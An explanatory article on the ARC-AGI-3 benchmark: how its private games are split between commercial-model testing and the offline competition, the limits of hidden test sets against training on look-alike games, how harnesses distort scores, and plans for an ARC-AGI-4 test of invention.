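ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models, which run on the companies' own computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. It keeps the other half for the competition, where programs run offline. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and harder.

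ARC Prize says that, because the games are hidden, "these games can't be memorized". That is true of the individual games, but developers could still train on a huge variety of invented games, some of which may resemble the private ones. Making the private games different from the public ones reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because developers can also invent games unlike the public ones.

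Unlike tests of commercial models, the competition requires winners to publish their systems. Other researchers can therefore examine how Yi-Chia Chen's system, or the Tufa Labs system that won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, got its skill. However, these systems are poor evidence about general ability because their developers built them for this benchmark. The foundation makes the same objection to specialised harnesses and keeps their scores off its official leaderboard.

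Private testing also can't establish why a model scored low. If a hidden game is presented in an awkward format, or through a harness that discards the model's reasoning, the score understates the model's ability just as much as it would on a public game. To separate these causes, testers would need to run each model on the same hidden games with and without its reasoning preserved, and in both text and picture form.

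The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Its first results will probably be the most informative about generalisation, because developers will have had the least time to prepare. But they will also be the most likely to be affected by unsuitable software, as the first ARC-AGI-3 scores were.

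Invention is harder to score than a finished level or a correct grid. The designers will have to decide what counts as a new idea, and whether an idea is new to the model or new to everyone. They will also need human results for comparison, because if only a few people can solve the tasks, a model that fails them may be no worse at inventing than most people.
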